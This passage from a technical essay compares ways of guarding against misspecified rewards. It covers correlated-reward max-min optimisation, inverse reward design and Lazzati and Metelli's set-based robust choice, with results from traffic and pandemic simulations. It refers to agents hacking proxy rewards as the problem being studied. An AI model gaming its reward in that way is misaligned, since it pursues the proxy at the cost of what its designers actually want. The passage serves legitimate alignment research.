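When its features are right, the linear version is the only method in this comparison with positive worst-case returns. With the true reward's features, its worst-case returns turn negative in both traffic and the pandemic. It then does worse than general max-min optimisation in traffic but still does better in the pandemic. The guarantee therefore depended on having the right features, as it did in Lavaland.

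The pandemic test is the closest that these experiments come to an unforeseen hazard. The proxy omits political cost, and the reference policy incurs none, just as Lavaland's training map contains no lava. Subtracting each policy's proxy return from its true return shows how much political cost it incurred:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
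| ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 | 2.23 |
| Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Linear max-min | −5.93 | −9.90 | 3.97 |

General max-min optimisation avoided political cost entirely, even though its reward had no term for it. The linear version, which had no feature for political cost, incurred the most but still had the best true return because its gains on the other terms were larger. It could ignore political cost and still do well because that cost was moderate, but an agent that ignored lava in the same way could be destroyed.

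The worst-case weights can also help a designer find weak points. In traffic, the adversary put most of its weight on the distance between vehicles for nearly every policy, which suggests checking that term first.

### How the approach differs from inverse reward design

Laidlaw and colleagues motivate their definition much as IRD does, by arguing that designers imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that works for it. The two approaches then use the designed reward differently:

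| | IRD | Correlated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy is informative | The training environment | States that the reference policy visits |
| Model of the designer | β, the alternative proxies and the agent that the designer observed | One number, r |
| Result | A probability for each true reward | A set of true rewards without probabilities |
| A hazard absent from the evidence | Keeps its prior | May be arbitrarily bad |
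| Main computation | An agent for each alternative proxy | One agent and a discriminator |

A reference policy is more specific than a training environment. IRD covers every behaviour that was possible in training, including some that nobody has tried, whereas the correlation covers only what the reference policy does. But IRD is meant for using a reward in a new environment, and in these experiments the agents hack the proxy in the same simulator where the correlation holds. To use the correlation method on a map with lava, someone would have to run the reference policy on that map and assume that the correlation still holds there.

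Replacing the designer model with a single correlation value makes the method tolerant of systematic mistakes. A correlation compares rewards state by state, so it may suit the designers in Booth and colleagues' study, most of whom judged each state by itself. The reward that made drinking for ever optimal could still be a good guide to ordinary behaviour.

Setting r also means assuming some of what IRD infers. In the two-route example, IRD infers from the designer's choice a 0.88 probability that grass is bad. Suppose the proxy penalises grass and a reference policy sometimes takes the road and sometimes the lawn. The proxy and the true reward can then correlate positively only if grass is bad, so the method treats this as certain. It cannot detect a sign error by the designer, whatever the value of r.

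Finally, an agent with only a set of possible rewards can't tell a remote possibility from a likely one, so it can't judge when a large gain is worth a small chance of a bad outcome, as an agent with a posterior can. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this in their evaluation by testing policies on 1,000 weight vectors for each value of r, drawn at random from those that satisfy the correlation. This resembles averaging over a posterior with a uniform prior. The general max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of r, and the linear version did best at particular values.

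### Nobody knows r

The guarantee depends on r, which can't be calculated from the designed reward alone. Underestimating r is safe in theory, because the bound rises with r for any policy with a positive average proxy reward. A cautious designer could therefore choose a low value and accept smaller gains. At worst, the agent would copy the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen at any r between 0 and 1, even when another policy improves both rewards.

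Low values of r often led to bad policies. Liu and colleagues report results for nine values of r in each of the four environments other than the language model. Only 13 of these 36 max-min policies had a higher true return than the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, r = 0.1 led to a true return of −18.5, against −12.0 for the reference policy. This policy's worst case was about −74,000, whereas the exact optimum of the bound could not have a worst case below 0, so training had ended far from the optimum. When Liu and colleagues set ORPO's penalty by its theoretical formula for the same values of r, 15 of 36 policies beat the reference policy, none of them in the tomato environment.

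All four policies chosen with their rule for setting r beat the reference policy. But the rule tends to favour trusting the proxy, because a higher r means a smaller set of possible true rewards, which raises the worst-case return of any policy with a positive proxy reward. They also suggest starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 to 0.4. This worked in the traffic and tomato tests, but in the pandemic and glucose tests both 0.3 and 0.4 gave policies that did much worse than the reference policy.

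Liu and colleagues' main reply is that r can be estimated. A person could score a sample of the reference policy's states by the true reward, and a program could compute the correlation with the proxy and a confidence interval. With 50 independent states and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75, and a cautious designer would plan with 0.39. This is probably the most practical option, but it requires evidence beyond the designed reward, and people may find it hard to score single states exactly. Liu and colleagues also propose minimising the largest regret over all values of r instead, but they haven't tested this.

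### Robust choice from other evidence

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also replace the posterior with a set in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They keep every reward that fits the demonstrations or comparisons they are given. Each piece of evidence defines a set of rewards, and they combine evidence by keeping only the rewards that all the sets share. They then choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. They say this is not a Bayesian method, because they know only that the true reward is in the set.

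The framework's listed kinds of evidence don't include a designed reward, but it can use anything that restricts the true reward to a set. Assuming that the true reward correlates with the designed one does that, so a program could combine this assumption with a person's comparison of two roads. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. If that loss is too large, the designer should collect more evidence before deploying anything.

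For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as regret, which doesn't depend on where zero is set and so avoids a problem that worst-case planning had in Lavaland. But minimising worst-case regret can be less cautious than worst-case planning. Suppose again that a clear road is worth 0 and a lava road is worth either −1 or +1. Worst-case planning takes the clear road, but an agent that minimises worst-case regret takes each road half the time, because always avoiding the lava could lead to as much regret as always driving into it. If the lava might be worth −100 instead of −1, the agent takes the lava road about 1% of the time. Its caution therefore depends on how bad the designer allows the unknown to be, and the set of possible rewards has to include that possibility from the start.
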